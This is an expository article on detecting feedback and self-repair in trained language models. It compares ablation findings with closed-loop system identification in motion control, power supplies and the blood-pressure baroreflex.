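# Detecting feedback and self-repair inside trained networks with system identification

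## Feedback, loop gain and self-repair: the basic ideas

Self-repair in a trained neural network occurs when an experimenter disables one part and later parts change in response, so that the output changes less than the loss of that part would suggest. Researchers have documented it mainly in language models, where it interferes with the common method of disabling a part and judging its importance by how much the answer worsens. Engineers and physiologists have met the same problem in machines and bodies that regulate themselves. They address it with system identification, which uses records of a system's inputs and outputs to work out how it behaves. Much of the field deals with systems that cannot be switched off during measurement.

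In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave language models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". In each model they found a small group of components that pick up the right name from earlier in the sentence and raise its score. They disabled more and more of these components, and compared the models at the point where the disabled ones had contributed half a point to the lead of "Mary" over "John". In Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, the lead rose by about 0.05. In Pythia-12B, which is about thirty times the size, it fell by 0.38. Something in the smaller model made up for the whole loss, but the output alone doesn't show what it was.

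### What a transformer adds up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds another vector to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds a result back.

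Each layer has many attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another, which is how "Mary" gets from the start of the sentence to its end. The MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector through a large set of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logits are then converted into probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

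Because everything in the stream is added to it, the logit for "Mary" is very nearly a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP layer, and an experimenter can read off each term. A vector added to the stream stays there for all later layers unless one of them writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, and guessed that it clears space for new information.

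### Direct effect and total effect

To ablate a component is to replace its output with something uninformative: zero, its average over many texts, or the output it gives on some unrelated text. The experimenter can then ask for either of two numbers. The direct effect is the change in the output when one component changes and every other component stays at its original value. The total effect is the change when one component changes and everything downstream is free to respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, whose title compares the network to the monster that grew new heads, took both definitions from the theory of causal inference. With Y for the logit of interest:

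total effect = Y(component changed, the rest free) − Y(original run)

direct effect = Y(component changed, the rest held fixed) − Y(original run)

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers. They had expected it to be larger, because removing a component takes away its own term in the sum and may also deprive later components of input they depend on. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

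The final rescaling complicates the sum a little. Researchers compute direct effects with the scale factor frozen at its original value, so any change in the factor counts as part of the response. Removing a vector from the stream often shrinks the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. This can look like repair even though no other component has changed its output.

Gupta and colleagues measured where the repair came from when they zeroed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The repair totaled 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the predicted name's score and now lowered it less. The net change in all the other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and the rescaling contributed nearly all the rest. They also found repair when heads were damaged but not deleted. In Pythia-410M, they rounded the weights of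 ten heads to four-bit precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits and the output fell by 0.54, so about a third of the loss reached the output.

### A thermostat and its loop gain

An engineer who saw two-thirds of a disturbance vanish would probably suspect negative feedback, in which a system measures its own output and counteracts any departure from a target. The usual example is a heated room with a thermostat. The room and its heater are the plant, the process being controlled. The thermostat is the controller, which senses the room's temperature and acts to correct it, and the target temperature is the set point. Most household thermostats just switch the heating on and off, but the arithmetic is easier for a heater whose power rises in proportion to how far the room is below the set point.

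Suppose that a cold night, with the thermostat disconnected, would pull the room d degrees below the set point. With the thermostat connected a smaller shortfall y remains. The controller senses y and calls for enough heat to warm the room by L times y. The shortfall that remains is the original disturbance less this correction:

y = d − L·y

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 + L)·y = d, and so

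y = d / (1 + L)

The loop gain L is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a signal, ignoring the sign reversal. If L = 4, a disturbance of 10 degrees leaves a shortfall of 2 degrees, because that shortfall produces 4 × 2 = 8 degrees of heating, which offsets all but 2 of the original 10. Engineers call the system open loop when they cut the feedback path and closed loop when they connect it, so 1/(1 + L) is the ratio of the closed-loop response to the open-loop response.

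The formula describes the room only after it has settled, not how it gets there. A loop with delays can swing back and forth for a long time, or never settle. No finite L brings the shortfall to zero, because this heater runs only when there is a shortfall. Controllers that add up the error over time can remove the remaining shortfall.

Physiologists use the same scheme for living bodies. Homeostasis, a word that Walter Cannon introduced, is the maintenance of steady internal conditions, such as temperature or blood pressure, while the surroundings change. The review *Homeostasis* traces the link with engineering to two papers of 1943, one of them by Norbert Wiener, Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, who worked closely with Cannon. The idea of a set point entered physiology through this analogy, but a steady level does not prove that the system contains a target value.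 *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that blood calcium and blood glucose have set points, and proposes a different model of how the body keeps them stable.

The formula gives a loop gain of 1.70/0.54 − 1, or about 2.1, for the damaged heads in Pythia-410M, but it assumes that there is a feedback loop.

### The same remainder without a loop

A system with no loop can leave just as little. Let a cause x reach the output by two routes. One carries it at full strength, and the other passes it through an intermediate part that multiplies it by a negative number g. The output is then

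y = x + g·x = (1 + g)·x

With g = −0.8, a cause of 10 leaves 2, the same amount the thermostat left. This is feedforward cancellation, and engineers sometimes build it in deliberately. For example, a heating system with an outdoor sensor can turn up the boiler when the weather changes, before the room has cooled. Biologists call this arrangement an incoherent feedforward loop, although no signal in it returns to its source.

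For every positive loop gain L, setting g = −L/(1 + L) leaves the same remainder. A single steady measurement, however precise, therefore cannot distinguish the two. That requires further experiments, such as varying the input over time or introducing a disturbance at a different point.

Feedforward and feedback fail differently. Reeves (2019), in *The engineering principles of combining a transcriptional incoherent feedforward loop*, points out that feedforward control needs fine tuning, and that engineers nearly always pair it with feedback for that reason. If both mechanisms weaken by an eighth, so that g goes from −0.8 to −0.7 and L from 4 to 3.5, the error left by feedforward rises from 2 to 3, while the error left by feedback rises from 2 to only 2.2. Feedforward also responds only to the cause it senses. If someone opens a window, the outdoor sensor registers no change, but the thermostat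 turns up the heat.

Research in biology gives some reason to think these two candidates are the main ones. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* describes a search by Ma and colleagues (2009) through all 19,683 ways of wiring three proteins, with 10,000 sets of parameters for each. They looked for adaptation, in which the output responds to a lasting change in the input and then returns close to its old level. Only 395 wirings adapted robustly, and all of them had either negative feedback or two opposed routes from input to output. *Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems* also gives these two structures as the general requirement for adaptation.

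Rushing and Nanda illustrate the cancelling route in language models with a hypothetical early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that reads the result and adds −0.7x, for a net 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's −0.7x, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of the x predicted by the direct effect. This is the formula above with g = −0.7. On this account, the later component was already offsetting the early one before the ablation, and the apparent "repair" is the removal of that offset.

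Another possibility also involves no loop. McGrath and colleagues write the output of a toy model as x plus a function f of x and the input, and ask which functions would make removing x harmless. One is f = −x, which cancels x completely. The other is a backup that contributes nothing while x has its normal value and supplies the whole missing amount otherwise. An ordinary ablation compares the intact model with only one damaged version, and two points cannot distinguish a linear response from a backup that switches on. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied the damage by degrees. They argue that the response is linear and comes from a fixed opposition already present in the intact model.

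The slight rise in Pythia-410M bears on the choice between feedback and a cancelling route. Steady negative feedback shrinks a disturbance but keeps its sign, so no positive L in d/(1 + L) can turn a fall into a rise. A cancelling route with g of about −1.1 would produce the rise. The rise is small and averaged over many prompts, so it is weak evidence, but Rushing and Nanda also found individual tokens on which the repair exceeded the original effect.

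### Why one pass contains no loop

The architecture settles part of the question. A forward pass is one run of the model from the input text to the logits of the next token, and within it signals move only from earlier layers to later ones. McGrath and colleagues rely on this in their method: when they ablate a layer, everything that is not downstream of it keeps exactly its old value. No component in the pass can respond to the effect of its own output, because by the time that effect exists the component has finished its work. There is no trip round a loop, and so no loop gain in the literal sense. (The same paper describes the late MLP layers as having a "negative-feedback/erasure effect". By the definitions used here only the second half of that phrase can be right.)

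Depth in a network cannot stand in for time in a feedback loop, although a loop drawn out over time is also a chain. A thermostat at noon responds to the effects of what it did at eleven, whereas layer 12 responds to the effects of what layer 11 did, and the two layers have different weights.

Even so, a chain of layers can come close to a loop if each one corrects the stream that they all share. Suppose an ablation leaves an error in the residual stream, and each later layer removes a fraction k of whatever error it finds there. One layer leaves 1 − k of the error, the next leaves 1 − k of that, and after n layers the remaining fraction is

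(1 − k)^n

With k = 0.2 and n = 8, about 17% of the error remains, close to the fifth that remained in the thermostat example. Eight layers that each removed 13% of the error reaching them would account for the result from the damaged heads in Pythia-410M, so this third formula fits the same two numbers as the others. Unlike them, it predicts that the remaining error depends on how many layers are left to correct it. With k = 0.2, 64% of an error that enters two layers before the end should remain.

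Self-correction needs a target, and the right answer is not available during the forward pass. Rushing and Nanda suggest a possible substitute in their iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer reduces its error. The stream also carries a signal that some task needs doing, and the first head capable of the task does it and cancels the signal. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is still there when a later head reads the stream. To support the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda built a small feedback loop by hand. They tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 medium and added it to the head's own input, and the head's contribution shrank. But other heads grew stronger under the same treatment, and some of the most basic kinds of head do not seem to undergo repair at all, so Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative.

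Measurements on ordinary text, with no ablation, support a weaker version of this picture. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. (The resemblance to k = 0.2 is a coincidence, since a cosine ignores how large the two vectors are.) Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, which counts against a formula that applies the same correction at each of eight layers. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found that an MLP layer damps what was written two layers earlier at 0.90 to 0.95 times the rate at which it damps what the previous layer wrote, although the overall cosine at that distance is close to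 zero. Damping can evidently persist while other contributions along the same direction hide it, which partly supports the formula, though a constant k is still an idealisation.

A real loop appears once the model writes more than one token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text, so its output becomes part of its input. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, report behaviour that could use this loop. They pushed models off topic by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the internal activations while the model runs. Occasionally a model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering continued. Ablation studies that measure only the logits of a single next token cannot involve this loop. In longer outputs,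 an experimenter can cut the loop by fixing the text in advance, and close it again by letting the model read what it has just written.

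## A motion system identified while its controller is running

Engineers who build precision machines often have to measure them with the feedback loop closed. Without the controller, the motor may drive the moving part past the end of its travel, and some machines are unstable without feedback. But to tune a controller, engineers need to know how the machine itself responds to a command, and they have to work this out from recordings made while the controller was correcting the motion.

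*On Frequency Response Function Identification for Advanced Motion Control* (Evers, Voorhoeve and Oomen, 2020) covers this problem using a test rig with two electric motors joined by a flexible connection. A voltage drives each motor, and an encoder measures its angle. The motors and their connection are the plant, and the controller computes the voltages from the measured angles. It is easiest to begin with one motor and ignore the other.

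### What the obvious estimate returns

The obvious procedure is to record the voltage u and the angle y, and to calculate how strongly y follows u. Engineers do this one frequency at a time. Any signal is a sum of sine waves, and a linear plant changes only the size and timing of each wave, so a single number G describes the plant at a given frequency. (It is a complex number, because it has to record the shift in timing as well as the change in size, but ordinary numbers will do for the examples here.) A number K describes the controller in the same way. Then

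y = G·u + v

u = r − K·y

Here v is noise, meaning everything that moves the measured angle apart from the voltage, and r is the excitation signal, a known disturbance that the experimenter adds to the voltage. Substituting each equation into the other gives

y = (G·r + v) / (1 + GK)

u = (r − K·v) / (1 + GK)

The product GK is the loop gain L. The problem is that the voltage in the last equation contains the noise. In an open-loop experiment, K is zero and the voltage is whatever the experimenter chose.

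The standard recipe, spectral analysis, multiplies y by u, averages the product over many stretches of the recording, and divides by the average of u times itself. (With complex numbers, the second factor in each product is the complex conjugate, marked with a star.) Since r and v are independent, products of one with the other average to zero. Only the power of the excitation, Φr, and the power of the noise, Φv, remain, and the factor |1 + GK|² cancels:

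estimate = (G·Φr − K*·Φv) / (Φr + |K|²·Φv)

Evers and colleagues give essentially this expression for their motion system. Without excitation, Φr is zero and the estimate is −1/K, the negative inverse of the controller, and no longer depends on the plant. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) credits this observation to several earlier authors and uses it to explain why common methods fail under feedback.

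If G = 2 and K = 3, the loop gain is 6. With excitation and noise of equal power, the estimate of G is (2 − 3)/(1 + 9) = −0.1, so the motor appears to turn very slightly backwards. With excitation 100 times as powerful as the noise, the estimate is (200 − 3)/(100 + 9), or about 1.8. Getting within one per cent of the true value requires excitation roughly a thousand times as powerful as the noise. A longer recording doesn't help, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

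The wrong sign arises because the controller responds to noise. Suppose that noise alone would raise the measured angle by 7 units, and the controller reduces this to 1 by setting the voltage to −3. The recording then shows a raised angle with a lowered voltage, as it would if the motor were wired backwards. Records of blood pressure and breathing can lead to the same error because the body acts as the controller.

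The remedy is to multiply by r instead of u. The experimenter chose r, so it is unrelated to the noise. The average of y times r is G·Φr/(1 + GK), and the average of u times r is Φr/(1 + GK). Dividing the first of these averages, which engineers call cross-spectra, by the second gives G, which is 2 in the example, whatever the noise power. In a finite recording the noise does not average out completely, so the estimate still scatters around the right value.

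### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Enqvist's lecture on closed-loop experiments, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, sorts the available methods into three families. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), by Urban Forssell and Lennart Ljung, puts the methods in a common framework and shows that most of them amount to different ways of writing the plant and noise models. The methods differ a good deal in what the experimenter has to know.

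The direct method uses only u and y and ignores the feedback. Its name is unrelated to the direct effect of a component. Spectral analysis applied in this way fails, as above, but fitting a model that predicts each new reading of y from earlier readings of u and y can succeed. Noise in a machine usually persists for a while, so part of it can be predicted from its own past and the rest cannot. The controller can react to the unpredictable part only after it occurs, so that part is unrelated to all earlier values of u. If the model predicts the persistent part correctly, its errors contain only the unpredictable part, and the feedback does not distort the estimate.

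The experimenter needs an accurate model of the noise but does not need to know anything about the controller, however complicated it is. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, study how to write the noise model to avoid the bias. In Enqvist's form, the squared bias is a product of three factors: the power of the unpredictable part of the noise relative to the input, the share of the input's power that arrived through the feedback, and the squared error of the noise model. The bias is therefore small if any one of them is small enough. Enqvist illustrates this with 10,000 samples from a simple plant under feedback. A model with the right structure for the plant but a crude one for the noise gave a biased estimate, and using the right structure for the noise as well made the estimate accurate.

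With the indirect method, the experimenter first estimates how the whole closed loop responds to r, which is an ordinary open-loop problem because r is free of noise. For the example this response is T = G/(1 + GK) = 2/7. Knowing the controller, the experimenter can then solve for the plant:

G = T / (1 − T·K)

This gives (2/7)/(1 − 6/7) = 2. The noise model can be wrong without biasing the result, but the controller has to be known very accurately. If K is really 3 but the experimenter uses 3.3, the formula gives 5, and if the experimenter uses 2.7, it gives 1.25. A ten per cent error in the controller can therefore more than double the estimate or cut it by over a third, and a higher loop gain would make the error in the estimate larger. Real controllers also depart from their specification, for instance when a voltage reaches its upper limit.

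The joint input-output method avoids this by treating both u and y as outputs of a system that r drives. The experimenter estimates the response of y to r, which is 2/7, and the response of u to r, which is 1/7, then divides the first by the second. The controller cancels in the division, so the experimenter doesn't need to know it. The classic version uses cross-spectra with r, as above. A two-stage version uses the estimated response of u to r to reconstruct the part of the voltage that came from the excitation, then fits the plant using that part as the input. Most joint methods need a record of r, and all of them become unreliable when the response of u to r is small, because they divide by it.

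The method that Evers and colleagues call indirect divides the response of y by the response of u, so it belongs to the joint family in Enqvist's scheme. They prefer it because engineers often do not know the controller exactly. They plotted this estimate and the direct one against the true response of the plant. The direct estimate, which was plain spectral analysis with no noise model, was clearly biased, while the indirect one followed the true curve. This comparison covers only one system, but the formula also predicts the direct estimate's bias.

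### The second motor

With both motors running, the same data can answer two different questions. Suppose the experimenter excites only the first motor. Its motion pulls on the second through the flexible connection, the second controller reacts, and the reaction pulls back on the first. Dividing the first motor's angle by its own voltage then gives

G11 − G12·K2·G21 / (1 + K2·G22)

where G11 is the response of the first angle to the first voltage, G12 is its response to the second voltage, and so on, while K2 is the second controller. Control engineers call this the equivalent plant. To obtain G11 alone, the experimenter has to excite each motor in turn and divide the two tables of responses as matrices. On the test rig, Evers and colleagues found that the two calculations gave significantly different models.

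The distinction between G11 and the equivalent plant closely matches the one between direct and total effects in a neural network. G11 is the effect of the first voltage when the second voltage stays fixed, and the equivalent plant is its effect when the second controller responds. If G11 and G22 are 2, the cross terms are 1 and K2 is 3, the direct effect is 2 and the total effect is about 1.57. Both are correct, but an engineer who designs the controllers one after another wants the equivalent plant, because the second loop will be running when the machine is in use.

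### How much excitation is enough

More power in the voltage does not by itself mean more information about the plant. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, derived the variance of the estimated plant for a model with n parameters (more exactly, of order n) and N samples, when both are large:

variance of the estimate ≈ (n/N) · Φv / Φu,r

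where Φu,r is the power of the part of u that comes from r. The part that the noise sends round through the controller contributes nothing. In the running example with equal powers, only a tenth of the voltage's power comes from the excitation, so the variance is ten times what an open-loop experiment with the same total input power would give.

The same variance expression holds for the direct method and for the indirect and joint methods that Gevers and colleagues examined, although the direct method attains it only with a correct noise model. Enqvist lists higher variance as a drawback of the indirect and joint methods. Both statements can be true because the variances are equal in the limit of a very large model and a very long recording, and real experiments are well short of that limit.

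High loop gain increases the variance of the estimates, because a controller that holds the machine still against disturbances also resists the experimenter's signal. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, show that for small noise and fixed excitation, the variance grows as (1 + L)², where L is the loop gain. With a loop gain of 6, the variance is 49 times the open-loop figure, and the experimenter would need seven times the excitation amplitude to compensate. All three families also divide by an estimate that noise can push close to zero, so the variance in a finite experiment can be infinite even though the typical error is modest.

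Abdalmoaty and Smith also point out that the direct and joint estimates coincide when the excitation repeats exactly and the experimenter divides the wave in y by the wave in u, because the r in the two responses cancels. If the experimenter averages y and u over many repetitions before dividing, the noise fades from both and the ratio approaches G. The bias formula still applies to spectral analysis, which averages products of y and u, because the product of the noise with itself never fades. Evers and colleagues accordingly recommend averaging out the noise before dividing. Their own excitation repeated every five seconds and was a sum of many sine waves with random offsets, so it covered a whole range of frequencies at once.

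What if the experimenter cannot add any signal at all? Gustavsson and colleagues give a simple case in which even the direct method with the correct model fails. The plant has two unknown numbers, a and b, and the controller is a plain multiplier g:

y(t) = −a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = g·y(t)

Here e(t) is the new random disturbance at time t. Substituting the controller equation into the plant equation gives y(t) = −(a − b·g)·y(t−1) + e(t), so the data determine only the combination a − b·g, even when g is known. With g = −1, for example, a plant with a = −0.5 and b = 1 produces the same record as one with a = 0 and b = 0.5. A second setting, such as g = −0.5, gives a second combination, and the two together determine a and b. Changing the controller during the experiment can thus replace an excitation signal. Gustavsson and colleagues also warn that an experimenter cannot in general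 confirm from the recording alone that they have found the right plant, since other plants would have produced the same data. This warning applies to any system whose feedback nobody can adjust.

### Nonlinear plants

The methods so far assume that doubling the input doubles the response. This is not true of a robot moving through air or water, because drag grows faster than speed. For such systems, a group at EPFL trains neural networks on closed-loop recordings. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) extended and tested it.

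Their indirect version follows the same steps as the linear one. A network learns how the closed loop turns r into y. Connecting a copy of the known controller around the network then undoes the effect of the feedback and leaves a model of the plant. The design restricts the network to stable responses. Under a mild condition on the controller, this guarantees that the controller can stabilise the resulting model. Their direct version feeds the recorded input u to the same kind of model.

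Meroi and colleagues compared the two on a simulated robot that moves in a plane, using 200 training runs and measuring only position. They scored each model on noise-free test runs, where 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average position. In one test they gave the plant model its own input, and in the other they ran it together with the controller.

| Training conditions | Direct, plant alone | Direct, with controller | Indirect, plant alone | Indirect, with controller |
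|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation 10, noise 0.1 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| Excitation 10, noise 2 | −7.0 | 87.8 | 60.9 | 82.7 |
| Excitation 1, no noise | −27.6 | 95.3 | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| Excitation 10, no noise | 83.2 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 92.0 |

With plenty of excitation and little noise, the choice of method hardly mattered. More noise ruined the direct model, as expected from the linear theory, because the noise was persistent and the method did not model it. Weak excitation ruined the direct model even without noise, because the input consisted almost entirely of the controller's reactions and carried too little information about the plant. The bias formula cannot explain this second failure, since there was no noise.

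The scores with the controller connected are more worrying, because a model that was worse than useless for the plant alone scored 95.3 once the controller was correcting it. Under heavy noise, the direct model even beat the indirect one on this test. Feedback hides model errors for the same reason it hides disturbances. In the linear example, doubling G from 2 to 4 changes the closed loop's response to r only from 0.286 to 0.308. An experimenter who checks a model only by how well it reproduces the intact system's behaviour may therefore accept one whose parts are badly wrong.

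The gap was even wider for an unstable plant. The indirect method reproduced the instability, but the direct methods returned a stable model in all 40 training runs. In a quarter of the runs, a standard direct network without the built-in guarantee gave a model that the real controller could not stabilise.

The indirect method is exact only in the linear case. Noise circulating through a nonlinear controller and plant does not average out completely, and Meroi and colleagues show that it leaves a bias proportional to the square of the noise. For small noise, this bias is much smaller than the direct method's error, which is proportional to the noise itself. The indirect method also requires a known controller. In these simulations the experimenters had written the controller, which is the most favourable case.

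### Measuring loop gain without opening the loop

Sometimes an engineer needs only the loop gain, not a model of the plant. The textbook way to find it is to cut the loop, feed a signal into one end of the cut and measure what comes out at the other. This is impractical in a power supply, which uses feedback to hold its output voltage steady. Xie (2018), in *Considerations for Measuring Loop Gain in Power Supplies*, explains that the amplifier in the loop magnifies even a small input error so much that the output could damage the equipment. In 1975, Middlebrook, at the California Institute of Technology, described an alternative in which the engineer leaves the loop closed, injects a small signal at one point, and compares the signals on the two sides of that point.

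The motor example shows how this works. Let the experimenter add r = 7 to the voltage, and ignore the noise. The voltage that reaches the motor is u = 7/(1 + 6) = 1. The motor turns by 2, and the controller responds with −6. Just before the injection point the signal is −6, and just after it the signal is −6 + 7 = 1. A signal of 1 has gone once round the loop and come back as −6, so the loop gain is 6:

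L = −(signal before the injection point) / (signal after it)

Without an injection, the two sides carry the same signal, so the formula gives −1 for any loop. The first calculation makes the same error, since multiplying K by the false estimate −1/K also gives −1. If there is noise, the engineer has to isolate the part of each signal caused by the injection, for example by measuring only at the injected frequency.

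An injected signal can be too small or too large to measure the loop gain accurately. If the loop gain is 1,000, only about a thousandth of the injected signal remains after the injection point. Xie calculates that an instrument able to detect 5 microvolts then needs an injection of at least 5 millivolts. In her measurements on a voltage regulator, source settings of 2 and 10 millivolts gave gains that were far too low at low frequencies. Settings of 50 and 100 millivolts corrected this but drove parts of the circuit to their limits at high frequencies, where the measured gain fell below the true one. A large signal at low frequencies and a smaller one at high frequencies gave good results across the whole range. It is therefore worth repeating the measurement at several amplitudes, because a gain that changes with the amplitude depends partly on the test signal.

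The choice of injection point can also distort the reading, because the part of a circuit after that point draws current from the part before it. According to the lecture notes *Accurately Measuring or Calculating Loop Gain*, if the impedance on the driving side is a tenth of that on the receiving side, the measured gain is 0.1 more than 1.1 times the true gain. A gain of 6 then reads as 6.7, which is tolerable, but a gain of 0.05 reads as 0.155, about three times its true value. For injection points where this distortion is a problem, Middlebrook combined two measurements, one with an injected voltage and one with an injected current.

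A harder problem arises when several loops act at once. N4L's *Testing multiple loop gain* works through a system with two loops, in which an injection into the first gives a reading of

L1 / (1 + L2)

in the notation used here. If the first loop has a gain of 6 and the second a gain of 2, the reading is 2, because the second loop counteracts part of the test signal. An injection into the second loop gives 2/7, or about 0.29. Only at a point that both loops share does the meter show their sum, 8. The lecture notes advise choosing a point from which a single path leads to the output. Where no such point exists, an engineer can still recover the sum from the two separate readings, but has to know that the second loop is there.

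## Blood pressure and breathing: loop gain in a living body

Several feedback loops act on an animal's blood pressure at once, and physiologists can sometimes disable the unwanted ones by cutting nerves. In the arterial baroreflex, one of the most important loops, sensors in the aorta and in the carotid sinuses in the neck detect blood pressure. When pressure falls, the brain increases the activity of the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels, and pressure recovers. *Closed-Loop Identification of Baroreflex Properties in the Frequency Domain* (Kawada, Saku and Miyamoto, 2021) divides the reflex into a controller, the neural arc, which runs from pressure to nerve activity, and a plant, the peripheral arc, which runs from nerve activity back to pressure.

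### Three analyses of the rabbit baroreflex

The group opened the loop in anaesthetised rabbits by isolating the carotid sinuses from the rest of the circulation and controlling the pressure inside them with a pump. The sensors there then responded to the pump instead of the animal's own blood pressure. The group also cut the vagus nerves and the nerves from the aortic sensors to keep other reflexes from interfering. Every half second they set the pump at random to either a high or a low pressure, so the signal contained both slow and fast changes. They recorded the activity of a sympathetic nerve to the heart and the blood pressure in the body.

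With the loop open, nothing in the rabbit can affect the pump, so ordinary spectral analysis gives the right answer. It showed that the neural arc responds more strongly to fast changes than to slow ones, up to about half a cycle per second, while the peripheral arc responds mainly to slow ones. The neural arc's extra response to fast changes partly makes up for the peripheral arc's weak one. When Kawada and colleagues removed that extra response from a simulation of the closed loop, pressure took a few seconds longer to recover from a sudden drop.

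For very slow changes, the curves fitted to the example rabbit give a neural gain of 0.066 microvolts of nerve activity per millimetre of mercury (mmHg), the usual unit of blood pressure, and a peripheral gain of 8.812 mmHg per microvolt. The loop gain is their product:

L = 0.066 × 8.812 ≈ 0.58

The microvolts cancel when the gains of the two arcs are multiplied, so the loop gain L doesn't depend on how well the electrode touches the nerve. By the formula 1/(1 + L), the reflex would leave 63% of a slow disturbance in place. This figure is rough, because the directly measured response from sinus pressure to blood pressure differed somewhat from the product of the two arcs, mostly at low frequencies. Kawada and colleagues attribute the difference to noise and nonlinearity.

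Loop gain also depends on how quickly the disturbance repeats. The fitted curves include delays of about 0.2 seconds in the neural arc and 1 second in the peripheral arc. They give a loop gain of about 0.35 for a pressure wave that repeats every 10 seconds, and 0.2 for one that repeats every 5.5 seconds. For the faster wave, the correction arrives half a cycle late, so it raises the pressure when it is already high and makes the wave about a quarter larger.

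The second analysis applied the same calculation to recordings from rabbits whose loop was closed, the same error that made a motor appear to be wired backwards in the previous section. The estimated gains had roughly the right shape, with the neural arc still favouring fast changes and the peripheral arc slow ones, but the timing was wrong. Each arc has its own delay, but the recording contains only one timing relation between pressure and nerve activity. The calculation uses it for both arcs, so a lead in one result always appears as an equal lag in the other. Between 0.01 and 0.5 cycles per second, the timing curve for the neural arc bent in the opposite direction from the true one. A recording from a conscious rabbit gave much the same result.

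As with the motor, noise pulls the estimate of one arc towards the inverse of the other. Noise from the brain alone would distort only the neural arc's estimate, and noise from the circulation alone would distort only the peripheral arc's, but a real animal has both sources. If the example rabbit had only brain noise, its neural gain would be estimated as 1/8.812, or 0.113 microvolts per mmHg, which is nearly twice the size of the true gain and has the wrong sign.

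For the third analysis, the experimenters needed an excitation signal that left the loop closed. They connected the isolated sinuses to an artery, so that the sensors again responded to the rabbit's own pressure, and then infused or withdrew blood according to a random command that could change every second. With this command as the excitation, the joint input-output method gives the neural arc. Inverting the division in the method's final step gives only the inverse of the neural arc, not the peripheral arc, because the infused blood changes the pressure directly without passing through the nerve. Identifying the peripheral arc requires a disturbance that enters at the nerve.

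Kawada and colleagues had no such signal, so they used the brain's own noise as the excitation. Once they knew the neural arc, they estimated this noise by subtracting the nerve activity the arc predicted from the recorded activity. They could not control the noise's strength at each frequency, which is partly why their estimate of the peripheral arc was scattered at low frequencies. Their estimate of the neural arc was scattered above half a cycle per second, where the infusions had little power. At other frequencies, both arcs had the expected shape, and their timings no longer mirrored each other.

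The published examples come from different rabbits, so differences between their curves reflect the animals as well as the methods. In a 1997 study, the same group had compared open-loop and closed-loop estimates within the same animals. They could not compare one high-frequency value, but they found no statistically significant differences in the other fitted values. Finding no significant difference is weaker evidence than showing close agreement, but it does suggest that the closed-loop method works where the excitation is strong enough.

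### The human baroreflex

Nobody can isolate the carotid sinuses of a healthy volunteer, so Yamasaki, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic and Integrative Framework for Understanding Human Sympathetic Arterial Baroreflex Function*, disturbed each arc separately in seven young men. They measured noradrenaline, which sympathetic nerves release, in the blood as a stand-in for nerve activity. They also gave a drug that blocked the vagus nerve's effect on the heart.

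Tilting a person head-up lets blood collect in the lower body, so the disturbance enters through the plant. The controller responds as usual, and the resulting pairs of pressure and noradrenaline readings show how it behaves. When people went from lying flat to a 60-degree tilt, average pressure at the level of the collarbone fell from 87 to 59 mmHg and noradrenaline tripled. Noradrenaline rose by an average of 8.92 picograms per millilitre for each mmHg fall in pressure. To measure the plant, the experimenters gave a second drug, which blocks signals in the sympathetic nerves. Pressure and noradrenaline both fell, and the ratio of the two falls gave a plant gain of 0.61 lying flat and 0.36 at a 15-degree tilt.

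Plotted on one graph, the two relationships are lines that cross at the point where the body settles, and Yamasaki and colleagues call this an equilibrium diagram. The loop gain is the product of the two slopes. Averaged over the seven men, it was 5.62 lying flat and 3.75 at 15 degrees:

1/(1 + 5.62) ≈ 0.15

1/(1 + 3.75) ≈ 0.21

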